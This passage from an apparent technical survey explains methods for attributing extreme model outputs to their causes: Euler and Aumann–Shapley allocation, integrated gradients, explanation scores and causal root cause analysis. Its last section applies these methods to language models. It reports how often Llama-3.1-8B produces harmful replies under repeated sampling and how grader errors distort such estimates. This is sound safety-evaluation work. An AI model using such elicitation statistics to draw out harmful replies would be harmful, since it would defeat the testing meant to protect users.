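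The three-feature model sums two components, $x_1$ and $100\,x_2x_3$. The table compares their Euler shares at the 99% level with two simpler measures.

| Component | Fall in expected shortfall if removed | Euler share | Expected shortfall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| $100\,x_2x_3$ | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum | 100 | 105 | 110 |

Only the Euler shares sum to the expected shortfall of 105. Tasche shows that the columns always come in this order if the risk measure is smooth, is subadditive and scales with size. The effects of removing components then sum to no more than the total risk, and no component's share exceeds its separate risk.

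### Tasche's economic argument

Many rules produce shares that sum to the total risk, so Euler allocation needs a further justification. Tasche justifies it by considering a bank that wants to earn as much as possible for the risk it takes. Let $m$ be the bank's expected profit and $\rho$ its risk, and suppose component $i$ has expected profit $m_i$ and receives a risk share $c_i$. The bank will want to expand a component if its ratio $m_i/c_i$ is higher than the bank's own ratio $m/\rho$. A good allocation should ensure that expanding such a component raises $m/\rho$, at least when the expansion is small.

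If component $i$ grows by a small fraction $h$, the bank's ratio becomes

$$\frac{m + h\,m_i}{\rho + h\,\rho_i'},$$

where $\rho_i'$ is the derivative of the risk with respect to the size of component $i$. When $\rho_i'$ is positive, this ratio rises with $h$ exactly when $m_i/\rho_i' > m/\rho$. The advice is therefore correct if $c_i = \rho_i'$. For any other share, some set of expected profits makes the advice wrong, so the Euler share is the only one that always works.

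Suppose, for example, that the two components of the three-feature model are a bank's business activities, and that $x_1$ earns 0.6 and the other earns 9.9. The total profit is 10.5 on a risk of 105, a ratio of 10%. The ratio for $x_1$ is 12% if its risk is its Euler share of 5, which implies that the bank should expand it, but only 8% if its risk is its Shapley share of 7.5, which implies that the bank should shrink it. The Euler share gives the right answer, because growing $x_1$ by 10% raises profit to 10.56 and risk to 105.5, which puts the bank's ratio slightly above 10%.

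This is a good argument for a bank that adjusts its positions gradually. It is less relevant to an engineer deciding whether to repair a fault, because a repair removes the fault completely.

### When the model is not a sum

Tasche notes that the argument depends heavily on the loss being a sum of its components. The severity predicted by a neural network is usually not a sum, but an analyst can still scale each feature slightly and differentiate the risk. For expected shortfall, this gives

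$$E\bigl[X_i\,\partial_i f(X) \mid f(X) \ge q_\alpha\bigr],$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the model with respect to feature $i$. Machine learning researchers call the quantity inside the average gradient times input.

In the three-feature model, treated as a polynomial, gradient times input is $x_1$ for the nuisance and $100\,x_2x_3$ for each fault. Averaged over the worst 1% of cases, these values are 5, 100 and 100. They sum to 205, but the expected shortfall is 105. Doubling all the features doubles $x_1$ but quadruples the product, so the model's output is no longer proportional to the size of its inputs and, by Euler's theorem, the attributions count the product twice.

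The values are still correct as sensitivities, although they don't work as shares of the total. If $x_2$ grows by 1%, the product in each double fault rises from 100 to 101, and expected shortfall rises by 1.

Gradients can also be too small. Suppose a grader's severity score is $60x$, capped at 100. At $x = 2$, the score is at its maximum and a small change in $x$ has no effect, so gradient times input is 0 even though $x$ is the only cause of the severity. This is a serious problem in the tail, because the worst outputs are often at or near the top of the scale.

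Tasche describes one remedy, from earlier work with Martin, that turns a nonlinear loss back into a sum. It splits the loss into the part that a set of features predicts, $E[f(X) \mid X_S]$, and a remainder, and applies Euler allocation to both. After subtracting the mean, the predicted part's share of the 99% expected shortfall is 0 for $x_1$, 9% for each fault and 100% for the pair of faults. These shares overlap and do not sum to one. Using them as a value function in the Shapley formula gives 0, 49.5 and 49.5, the same values as averaging SHAP over the tail.

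### Integrating along a path

A more direct remedy is to add up the effects of many small steps from a baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this along a straight line and call the result integrated gradients:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(x' + \lambda(x - x')\bigr)\,d\lambda.$$

At each point on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, the rate at which the output changes is the sum of each feature's partial derivative times $x_i - x_i'$. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change, so the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the capped-score example, the gradient is positive until the score reaches its maximum five-sixths of the way along the line, and the attributions sum to the full 100.

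In a double fault with a baseline of zero, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $100\lambda$, because $x_3$ has grown only to $\lambda$. This derivative averages 50 along the line, so each fault gets 50. The nuisance gets its actual value, which averages 5 over the worst 1% of cases. The attributions are 5, 50 and 50, which sum to 105.

This calculation uses the full model's worst cases throughout. Aumann–Shapley allocation instead scales the whole distribution of inputs and finds the worst cases again at each step. In Scaringi and Bianchetti's form, it extends the Shapley value to players who can join a coalition in fractions. If every feature were cut into thousands of equal pieces and the pieces were added in random order, about the same fraction of each feature would be present at almost any time.

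Applied to the expected shortfall of a model with a zero baseline, the allocation is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 E\bigl[X_i\,\partial_i f(\lambda X) \mid f(\lambda X) \text{ is in its worst } 1\%\bigr]\,d\lambda.$$

If the model is a sum, the derivative of the risk is the same at every scale, so $A_i$ equals the Euler share. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes integrated gradients as the same Aumann–Shapley rule applied to a model's output.

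In the three-feature model, the output at scale $\lambda$ is $\lambda x_1 + 100\lambda^2x_2x_3$. The product grows slowly at first. A double fault without the nuisance has severity $100\lambda^2$, while the nuisance alone has severity $10\lambda$, so the double fault becomes worse only after $\lambda$ passes 0.1. There are two stages:

| Part of the path | Worst 1% of cases | Average for $x_1$ | Average for each fault |
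|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below 0.1 | Half are double faults with the nuisance, half have the nuisance without a double fault | 10 | $50\lambda$ |
| $\lambda$ above 0.1 | All are double faults, half of them with the nuisance | 5 | $100\lambda$ |

The nuisance gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Each fault gets 0.25 from the first stage and 49.5 from the second, for a total of 49.75. These attributions also sum to 105. The next table compares them with the earlier results.

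| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, averaged over the tail | 5 | 100 | 100 | 205 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over the tail | 5 | 50 | 50 | 105 |
| Aumann–Shapley allocation | 5.5 | 49.75 | 49.75 | 105 |
| Shapley values of expected shortfall | 8.33 | 48.33 | 48.33 | 105 |

The last three rows differ in how much they count the risk that the nuisance $x_1$ would cause if the faults were absent or weak. Integrated gradients use only the current tail, where $x_1$ adds 5 on average. Aumann–Shapley allocation counts its contribution as 10 for the first tenth of the path, and the Shapley formula does so in four of the six orders. An analyst who wants to explain the failures that occur now should use integrated gradients over the fixed tail. Aumann–Shapley allocation is better for explaining how the risk would build up if all the inputs grew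 together.

The straight-line path is also a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorems singling out integrated gradients fix the type of attribution and the path in advance. Integrated gradients also needs derivatives along the path, which may not exist in networks with ReLU or maximum functions.

### Attribution at each output level

Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, attribute a network's output at every level from low to high. For a network $\mu$, they average gradient times input over the cases where the output equals a chosen quantile:

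$$S_j(\alpha) = E\bigl[X_j\,\partial_j\mu(X) \mid \mu(X) = q_\alpha\bigr].$$

Under smoothness conditions, $S_j$ is the derivative of value-at-risk with respect to proportional scaling of feature $j$. Averaging $S_j$ over all levels above 99% gives the corresponding derivative of expected shortfall.

These first-order terms have the same double counting as before. Merz and colleagues correct for it with a Taylor expansion, which uses the derivatives at an input to approximate the output at a reference point. With zero as the reference point, the expansion to second order is

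$$q_\alpha \approx \mu(0) + \sum_j S_j(\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}(\alpha),$$

$$T_{jk}(\alpha) = E\bigl[X_jX_k\,\partial_j\partial_k\mu(X) \mid \mu(X) = q_\alpha\bigr].$$

The terms with $j = k$ correct for curvature in a single feature, and the others measure interactions between pairs of features. To get one number per feature, the method splits each interaction equally between the two features.

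We can apply the same correction to the worst 1% of cases in the three-feature model, where the first-order terms are 5, 100 and 100, and the interaction between the faults is 100. Subtracting half of the interaction from each fault's term leaves 5, 50 and 50, the same as integrated gradients. The match is exact because the model contains no term more complex than a product of two features. In a more complicated network, the expansion is an approximation, but an analyst can check it by comparing the sum with the actual quantile.

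#### The choice of reference point

The approximation is usually poor if the reference point is far from the inputs. Merz and colleagues therefore look for a point near the middle of the data. They define an error for each quantile from 1% to 99%, then adjust the reference point by gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared errors. The search may stop at a local minimum, so the result can depend on where it starts.

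This procedure gives all 99 levels equal weight, and only five of them are at 95% or above, so a reference point that works well overall can work badly in the tail. When this happens, Merz and colleagues suggest using a separate reference point for a range such as 95% to 99%. Attributions in that range should then be more accurate, but they are no longer comparable with those at other levels because they measure departures from a different reference point.

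#### The bicycle network

Their main example uses 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, from 2011 and 2012. A network predicts the share of rentals by casual rather than registered users from the time, the calendar and the weather. This share averages 17%. The network has three hidden layers of 20, 15 and 10 units, which use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function, so that second derivatives exist. The attribution applies to the network's output before a final function converts it to a share between 0 and 1.

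An ordinary importance measure, which shuffles one feature at a time, ranked hour, working day and temperature far above the rest. The attribution by output level also identified month, and it showed how the features' roles changed:

- At low output levels, working days and cold or winter conditions pulled the predicted casual share down. Temperature, month and working day explained the 20% level before interactions were added.
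- At the 60% level, the hour of the day was important.
- At high output levels, days off and warm weather were typical. The effect of temperature also varied less from case to case than at low levels.

The strongest interactions were among working day, hour and month. They mattered mainly at low levels, and including them changed the apparent importance of the hour at the 20% level. A model that only added up separate effects would not have captured them.

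With the interactions included, the approximation closely followed the network's actual quantiles. Four separately trained networks also gave similar overall patterns, although their reference points differed. These results are good evidence that a feature's importance can depend on the output level. They are weaker evidence about extreme outputs, because the detailed comparison stops at the 80% level and the estimates smooth across neighbouring cases. The bandwidth is about a tenth of the data, so the estimate at the 99% level also draws on much less extreme cases.

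### Models with jumps

Gradients miss effects that occur only when an input crosses a threshold. For example, a borrower may repay a loan in full if the value of their assets stays above some level and default if it falls below. The lender's loss is constant on each side of the threshold and jumps at it. The derivative of the loss with respect to the asset value is therefore almost always zero, even though defaults cause all the losses.

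Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2023), in *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models*, study losses of the form

$$L = \sum_j g_j(Z)\,\mathbf{1}\{X_j \le d_j\}.$$

Event $j$ occurs when $X_j$ is at or below the threshold $d_j$, and adds $g_j(Z)$ to the loss. A small change in $X_j$ moves only a few cases across the threshold, but the loss in each of them changes by the full jump $g_j(Z)$. Halving the change halves the number of cases that cross but leaves the jumps the same size. The crossings therefore change the risk at a definite rate, which the average of the ordinary derivatives leaves out.

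The rate is easiest to read for a change that raises the probability $p_i$ of event $i$. Let $L_{-i}$ be the loss without that event, and let $(a)_+$ mean $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The corrected derivative of expected shortfall is then

$$\frac{\partial ES_\alpha}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\bigl[(L_{-i} + g_i - q_\alpha)_+ - (L_{-i} - q_\alpha)_+ \mid X_i = d_i\bigr].$$

For the cases just at the threshold, we calculate how far the loss exceeds the quantile with the event and without it, average the difference, and divide by the share of cases in the tail.

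In the three-feature model, suppose that $x_2$ becomes 1 when hidden wear crosses a threshold. At the 98% level, the quantile is 10 and expected shortfall is 57.5. At 99%, the double faults make up exactly the whole tail, so the derivative is undefined. For a case at the threshold, the output never exceeds 10 without the fault. With the fault, there is a 10% chance that $x_3$ is also 1, in which case the output exceeds 10 by 95 on average. The fault therefore raises the average excess over 10 by 9.5, and dividing by the tail probability of 0.02 gives a derivative of 475. Raising the probability of the fault from 10% to 11% should then raise expected shortfall by 4.75, to 62.25, and a direct calculation confirms this.

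Pesenti and colleagues let the analyst choose whether to shift all of an input's values, scale them, raise the probability of an event or change only the input's tail. For a loan portfolio, scaling a borrower's loss on default gives the Euler share. The other changes use different units, so the results need not sum to the total risk, and comparisons between features depend on the type of change.

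#### Marginal and cascade sensitivity

A marginal sensitivity measures the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed. A cascade sensitivity also includes the effect of the other inputs changing according to their statistical dependence on that input. To calculate the cascade sensitivity, Pesenti and colleagues write every other input as a function of the changed input and independent noise, then add the direct effect to the effects through each of the other inputs. The two sensitivities are equal when the inputs are independent.

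If two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.5, raising the first by 1 also raises the second by 0.5 in the cascade calculation. This makes sense only if the first input drives the second, as when a recession causes several borrowers to default. A warning light that comes on with a fault has a marginal sensitivity of zero, but a cascade calculation would attribute the fault's effect to the light. The cascade version is therefore appropriate only when the analyst has outside evidence about which input drives which.

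#### A test with reinsurers

Pesenti and colleagues tested the marginal formulas on a simulated insurer with 12 lines of business and eight reinsurers, companies that agree to pay part of its claims. The insurer loses money when a reinsurer that owes it a payment defaults. Six reinsurers each cover moderately high losses in two lines. The other two each cover the next, more extreme layer in six lines.

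At the 97.5% level, value-at-risk was about equally sensitive to most of the reinsurers and fairly insensitive to the last two. Expected shortfall was much more sensitive to those two, and their importance grew faster than the others' as the level rose towards 99%. A manager who relied on value-at-risk would have missed the danger of depending on two companies for the most extreme claims.

The estimates were stable but required a lot of simulation. Cases exactly at a threshold have probability zero, so the method uses cases in a narrow band around it. The study used a separate set of 500,000 simulated cases for each reinsurer. Decision trees also have jumps, and the theory could in principle apply to them, but Pesenti and colleagues leave this to future work.

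### Cost and use compared with Shapley values

Gradients take much less computation than Shapley values when the model is a differentiable network, because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all features at once. The table uses the earlier case of 20 features, 10,000 rows and 738 sampled orders, with an assumed tail of 100 rows and 50 steps per path.

| Method | Ordinary model runs | Backward passes |
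|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input over the tail | 10,000 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients over the tail | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Aumann–Shapley allocation | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values of expected shortfall | 140 million | 0 |

Aumann–Shapley allocation needs more runs than integrated gradients because it has to find the tail again at each step. The compute needed for the gradient methods also grows more slowly with the number of features. *Exact Trade-Level Attribution of FRTB-IMA Capital* (Sui, 2026) uses a similar backward pass to attribute a bank's capital to its trades without recalculating the capital for each one.

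Computing time matters less for portfolios, where an analyst can reuse stored losses. Scaringi and Bianchetti compared several ways of dividing a bank's risk and preferred Shapley values. Banks often calculate value-at-risk from a limited number of historical scenarios, in which case the Euler share requires smoothing or another approximation, while Shapley values need only the risk measure itself.

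The choice also depends on whether a feature can sensibly take intermediate values. A bank can hold half a position and a patient can receive half a dose, so a path from zero to the actual value makes sense. A fault either occurs or doesn't, but gradient methods still use the model's output at values in between. Chen's Shapley method only needs outputs with each feature at its baseline or observed value.

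Integrated gradients can give different attributions for two models that agree on every possible input. Suppose the three-feature model used $100\,x_2^2x_3$ instead of $100\,x_2x_3$. Its outputs and Shapley values would be the same because $x_2$ is always 0 or 1, but integrated gradients over the tail would give $x_2$ about 66.7 and $x_3$ about 33.3, instead of 50 each. Training a network only on zeros and ones doesn't determine how it behaves between them, so its gradients can rank two equally important faults differently for no meaningful reason.

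## Explaining a single rare output

After an incident, an investigator has one severe output to explain. SHAP explains the output's size by splitting the difference between it and the average output among the features. Several researchers instead explain why such an unlikely event happened, by measuring how much more likely each cause made it. Their answer depends on whether they take the difference or the ratio of the probabilities.

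### Why subtraction undervalues rare causes

*Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) illustrates the difference with an AND gate, a system that fails only if two independent events happen together. One is a rare cause with probability $10^{-9}$ and the other is a common condition with probability 0.1, so the system fails with probability $10^{-10}$.

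If the rare cause occurs, the failure probability rises from $10^{-10}$ to 0.1. This is an increase of only about 0.1, because the common condition must still hold, but it multiplies the probability by a billion. The rare cause supplies nine of the ten factors of ten between $10^{-10}$ and 1, so its share on a logarithmic scale is 0.9.

| Measure | Rare cause | Common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in failure probability | 0.1 | About $10^{-9}$ |
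| Shapley value of the probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The increases in the first row sum to only 0.1, because most of the rise to certainty requires both events. The Shapley formula divides this joint part but gives the two events nearly equal shares. The Shapley values also barely depend on the rare cause's probability. If that probability were 0.001, the cause's Shapley value would still be 0.55, while its logarithmic score would fall to 0.75.

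### The explanation score

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, introduced the logarithmic measure as the explanation score:

$$\mathcal{E}(x \to y) = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y = y \mid do(X = x))}{\log P(Y = y)}.$$

The score is 1 if the cause guarantees the event, 0 if it leaves the event's probability unchanged, and negative if it makes the event less likely.

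The notation $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to $x$ from outside and letting the rest of the system run as usual. This differs from observing that $X$ equals $x$. Seeing the earlier warning light for $x_2$ raises the probability of a double fault from 1% to 10%, but switching the light on by hand leaves the probability at 1%, so the light's explanation score is 0. For a machine learning model, an analyst can intervene by fixing the chosen features and drawing the others from their ordinary joint distribution.

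In the three-feature model, let the event be an output above 50, which has a probability of 0.01. Setting $x_2$ to 1 raises this to 0.1, so the score of $x_2$ is

$$1 - \frac{\log 0.1}{\log 0.01} = 0.5.$$

By symmetry, $x_3$ also scores 0.5, and $x_1$ scores 0 because it can't affect whether the output exceeds 50.

The scores depend on how the event is defined. For the row $(10,1,1)$, an investigator might ask why the output was at least 110, which happens with probability 0.005. The scores are then 0.13 for $x_1$ and 0.43 for each fault. For the row $(0,1,1)$, the corresponding event is an output of at least 100, and the scores are again 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for each fault, whereas SHAP gave $x_1$ a value of −5 in that row.

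The scores sum to 1 in these examples because every cause with a positive score is necessary and the causes are independent. The scores don't always sum to 1. If either of two faults is enough for failure and both occur, each scores 1, and so does the pair. Oesterle and colleagues want this result because each fault fully explains the failure by itself.

The method looks for the smallest group of features whose score is close to 1. In a test on a credit-risk model with about 20 features, age group, housing and job status together explained one high-risk prediction. Fixing these three features kept the prediction almost constant while the other 18 were drawn at random. The prediction was less stable when the three features with the highest SHAP values were fixed instead. On average over many applications, the two methods gave similar stability, but the group search also showed how many features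 were needed. The search takes a lot of computation when only large groups explain the event, and this version of the score works for continuous outcomes only if the analyst first turns them into events.

### The case for and against logarithms

The main argument for the logarithmic scale is that a rare event needs a rare explanation. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, point out that a weekly event can't explain a sharp, unexpected fall in the Dow Jones index. A score based on ratios helps the investigator find whatever was unusual that day.

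Haghighat and Janzing add an argument about necessity. Suppose that the cause never makes the event less likely and that no hidden factor influences both. If the event has probability $p$ and the cause has score $\mathcal{E}$, the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause is at least

$$1 - p^{\mathcal{E}}.$$

A score of only 0.2 guarantees that this probability is at least 63% for an event that has a 1 in 148 chance of occurring, because other sufficient causes are also rare and unlikely to have been present at the same time.

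The same bound shows why a cause with a low score can still be important. In the AND gate, the common condition scores only 0.1, but the bound gives a 90% probability that it was necessary, and it always is. If the rare cause is a lightning strike and the common condition is an unplugged surge protector, the lightning gets 90% of the explanation, but the owner can control only the surge protector. Like Shapley attributions, the scores don't show which repair would work best.

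Like the exceedance probability, the score also ignores how far an output lies beyond the threshold.

### Tracing an outlier to its root cause

The logarithmic approach comes from root cause analysis, which looks for where in a system a fault began. The variables in such a system can influence each other. For example, when a shop's website is slow, its database and shipping service may be slow too, each either because it has a fault or because it is waiting for a faulty service.

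Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how unusual a value $x$ is by the probability of a value at least as extreme:

$$S(x) = -\log P\bigl(\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\bigr).$$

The function $\tau$ defines "extreme", for example as distance from the mean. To divide the score of a target variable among its causes, Budhathoki and colleagues take four steps:

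1. Draw a causal graph, and fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes. The noise is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.
2. Calculate the noise of every variable in the event under investigation.
3. Redraw the noise of some variables from its normal distribution, keep the rest as they were, and estimate the probability that the target is again at least as extreme.
4. Repeat this for different sets of variables, and apply the Shapley formula to the negative logarithms of the probabilities.

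In an example with a slow website, the web service gets 58% of the outlier score and the database gets 40%. The buying and shipping services were also slow, but they get only 1% each because their delays came from the database.

Using a variable's noise term avoids attributing to that variable an anomaly that came from its causes. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $X$ is 2 and $N$ is 1, then $Y$ is 3, which is about 2.1 standard deviations of $Y$, so $Y$ is a slightly stronger outlier than $X$. But a noise value of 1 or more occurs 16% of the time, so $Y$ is an outlier mostly because of $X$.

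Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated outliers with known causes. It ranked the causes better than ordering the variables by their distance from the mean. The advantage shrank as they removed up to 40% of the links from the causal graph, but the method never did worse than the simple ordering. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow just below where three English rivers meet, and it attributed the flow mainly to the rivers upstream. This result is sensible, but the test was easy because the flow there is nearly the sum of the three rivers' flows.

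#### A large effect can get a small share

The method's scores can fail to reflect how much each cause contributes to the size of the outlier. Budhathoki and colleagues show this with a target $Y = \alpha X + N$, in which $X$ and $N$ are standard normal and have the same observed value. If $\alpha$ is 10 and both values are 2, then $Y$ is 22, and $X$ contributes 20 of that. Yet $X$ and $N$ each get half of the outlier score. If we redraw either one and keep the other, $Y$ reaches 22 again only if the new value is at least 2, which has a probability of 2.3% in both cases.

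This result is sensitive to the threshold. If the event is an output of at least 20 instead of 22, $X$'s share is 85%, because $Y$ can now reach the threshold half the time when $N$ is redrawn. Budhathoki and colleagues consider relaxing the threshold this way but decide against it because it would add another setting. They expect the problem to shrink when there are many variables. With only a few, an analyst can try several thresholds and see whether the shares change.

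#### Working with less information

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia et al., 2024) identifies practical problems with this approach. The approach needs a causal graph and an equation for every variable, applies those equations in regions with little data, and uses Shapley values, which take a lot of computation. The outlier score is also hard to estimate. With $k$ observations, the simple estimate can't exceed $\log k$, so recognizing a one-in-ten-billion event takes at least ten billion observations.

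They propose simpler methods for cases with a single root cause. One picks the variable with the highest outlier score and needs no graph. It relies on Janzing and colleagues' proof that if one variable has a score of at least $c$, the probability that another has a score of at least $c + \delta$ is at most $e^{-\delta}$, or about 5% for $\delta = 3$. The bound still allows an effect to score slightly higher than its cause, as $Y$ did in the example with $X$. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) extends the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones.

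Looking for individual causes can also fail when several faults act together. Oesterle and colleagues simulated a cloud application with ten services, in which some services failed only if several others did. With two faults, most methods found the causes every time. With more than two, the accuracy of Budhathoki and colleagues' method fell sharply, while the search for groups of causes remained close to 100% accurate.

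### Checking a causal story

People usually explain an accident as a chain of events, and a root cause can have a high explanation score even if the chain is wrong. Haghighat and Janzing therefore define a pathway explanation score, which also requires the intermediate events to be likely:

$$1 - \frac{\log P(\text{all events in the pathway} \mid do(\text{root causes}))}{\log P(\text{final event})}.$$

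In a simple chain, the probability in the numerator is the product of the probabilities of the links after the root cause.

One example of the score uses a language model's explanation of how an imaginary American became homeless long-term. In the explanation, poorly treated schizophrenia led to lost jobs, then eviction, then a lack of family support, and finally homelessness. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probabilities of the four links as 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0044, compared with an estimated 0.0005 for long-term homelessness in general, so the pathway score is only 0.29. The third link is the weakest, because an eviction doesn't explain why the person's parents had died and a sibling had cut off contact. A direct link from the illness to the loss of support would explain the sibling's decision better.

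A pathway is testable because it states which parts of the system behaved normally. Let $L$ be the negative logarithm of the product of the links, and $m$ the number of events that are not root causes. If more extreme causes always make extreme effects at least as likely, a system working normally produces a value of $L$ or higher with probability at most

$$e^{-L}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{L^i}{i!}.$$

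For the homelessness story, $L$ is 5.43 and $m$ is 4, which gives about 0.21. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so it gives no reason to reject the story, even though the story's explanation score is low. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is false.

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses similar reasoning to test the causal graph itself. Its tests measure how far each variable's outlier score exceeds the scores of its direct causes. A large excess in a variable that supposedly behaved normally is evidence against the graph.

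A high score or a passed test does not prove that a causal story is true. In the homelessness example, the same language model produced both the story and the probabilities, so the calculation could reveal an inconsistency but not whether the probabilities were right.

### Integrating gradients back to normal data

Gradient methods can also explain a single outlier. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) introduces BIGEN, which applies integrated gradients to the noise terms but assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with a method called SIREN.

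SIREN replaces the straight line of ordinary integrated gradients with a path that it learns from normal data:

1. Train networks to estimate how the log density of each noise term changes with its value. Statisticians call this gradient the score function, which is unrelated to the explanation score.
2. Start from the noise values of the outlier, and take a small step towards more likely values, with a little randomness added.
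3. Repeat until the values look normal. Diffusion models use the same process to turn random noise into images.
4. For each variable, add up the gradients multiplied by the steps, using the fitted causal equations to carry its effect through to the target.
5. Average the results over many random paths.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that the attributions satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property. They claim an asymmetry property in place of symmetry, under which each variable is attributed the amount it adds when the variables enter in causal order.

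SIREN's proof of completeness does not apply to its attribution formula. The formula multiplies each variable's integral by half the distance between its outlying and normal values, but the proof absorbs this factor into the quantity being explained. For example, moving a single standard normal variable from 0 to 3 raises the negative log density by 4.5, while the formula gives 6.75. The argument for asymmetry is also incomplete, because it rests only on the observation that the target is more sensitive to some variables than to others. SIREN's attributions may still rank causes well, but their sizes are not reliable shares of a total.

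The experiments test only the rankings. The table gives average results on a scale where 100 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Random causal graphs | Online shop | Supply chain, first-ranked cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| Budhathoki and colleagues' Shapley method | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Distance from the mean | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

All three tests used simulated faults. SIREN clearly did best on the random graphs, which had nonlinear relationships and up to three root causes. In the online shop, where the relationships were linear, the Shapley method did just as well. SIREN assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph, so these results don't show how well it would work with a wrong one.

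### One cause or many

Whether to look for a single cause depends partly on how the inputs are distributed. Haghighat and Janzing discuss an output that is the sum of independent inputs with the same distribution. An extreme sum usually comes from all the inputs being fairly large if they are Gaussian, but from one enormous input if their tails are heavy enough. Haghighat and Janzing take the heavy-tailed result from Armendáriz and Loulakis.

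The most likely way for two independent inputs to produce a large total depends on their distribution. If both are standard normal, their joint density falls as the sum of their squares rises. For a total of 6, the density at 3 + 3, where the squares sum to 18, is about 8,000 times higher than at 6 + 0, where they sum to 36. If instead each input exceeds any value $x \ge 1$ with probability $1/x^2$, a total above 100 is much more likely to come from one large input. The probability that at least one input exceeds 100 is about 0.0002, while the probability that both exceed 50 is only 0.00000016.

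Extreme outputs often have a single root cause in the heavy-tailed system, but often have several in the Gaussian one. This reasoning applies to extremes that arise from ordinary variation, such as the worst of a million outputs. If something outside the system has changed it, a single fault can be the cause even when all the inputs are Gaussian. If several independent parts of the system change at once, Haghighat and Janzing suggest looking for a common cause.

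The result also applies only to sums. In the three-feature model, the faults multiply, so every double fault has two necessary causes, however rare either fault is.

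## Applying the methods to language models

A language model's prompt and reply are text rather than numbers. Before using any of the earlier methods, an analyst has to score the reply's severity, decide which sources of randomness to include, and split the prompt into features.

### Severity, randomness and features

A simple rule can score some behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that waste computing power. It measures a reply's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its repetition by $1 - D_2D_3D_4$, where $D_n$ is the number of distinct $n$-token sequences in the reply divided by the total number of $n$-token sequences. A reply that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 0, and one that repeats a phrase thousands of times scores almost 1.

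Identifying harmful replies usually requires a grader, often another language model. The grader in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a reply counts as harmful at 0.75 or above. Graders make mistakes, which matter most when harm is rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. Among a million replies, it flags at most 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. An attribution of the flagged replies would then mostly explain the grader's mistakes, so someone should check a sample of those replies before running the attribution.

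Replies also vary when the prompt is fixed, because the model normally picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Testing each prompt once can miss behaviours with a low elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random replies per query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the queries.

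This randomness limits how much prompt features can explain. Let $p(x)$ be the elicitation probability of prompt $x$, and $p$ its average over all prompts. The variance of the failure indicator has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(p(X)\bigr) + E\bigl[p(X)(1-p(X))\bigr].$$

Some of the variance in whether a reply fails comes from differences between prompts, and the rest comes from the random choice of reply. If 1% of prompts fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail, differences between prompts account for only about 1% of the variance, even though only certain prompts can fail. A target analysis of single replies would therefore leave about 99% of the variance unexplained. An analyst can avoid this by attributing $p(x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ produces a failure, instead.

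The features can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. Deleting a sentence may leave a pronoun that refers to nothing, and the output may change because of the broken text rather than the missing information. Chen and Guo replace short phrases with neutral ones, for example replacing "earnings" with "financial statement". *Tokengeist* (2026) leaves the text in place but blocks the model's attention to one part of it. Using larger features usually leaves more natural prompts but gives less detailed attributions.

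### Estimating the probability of a rare output

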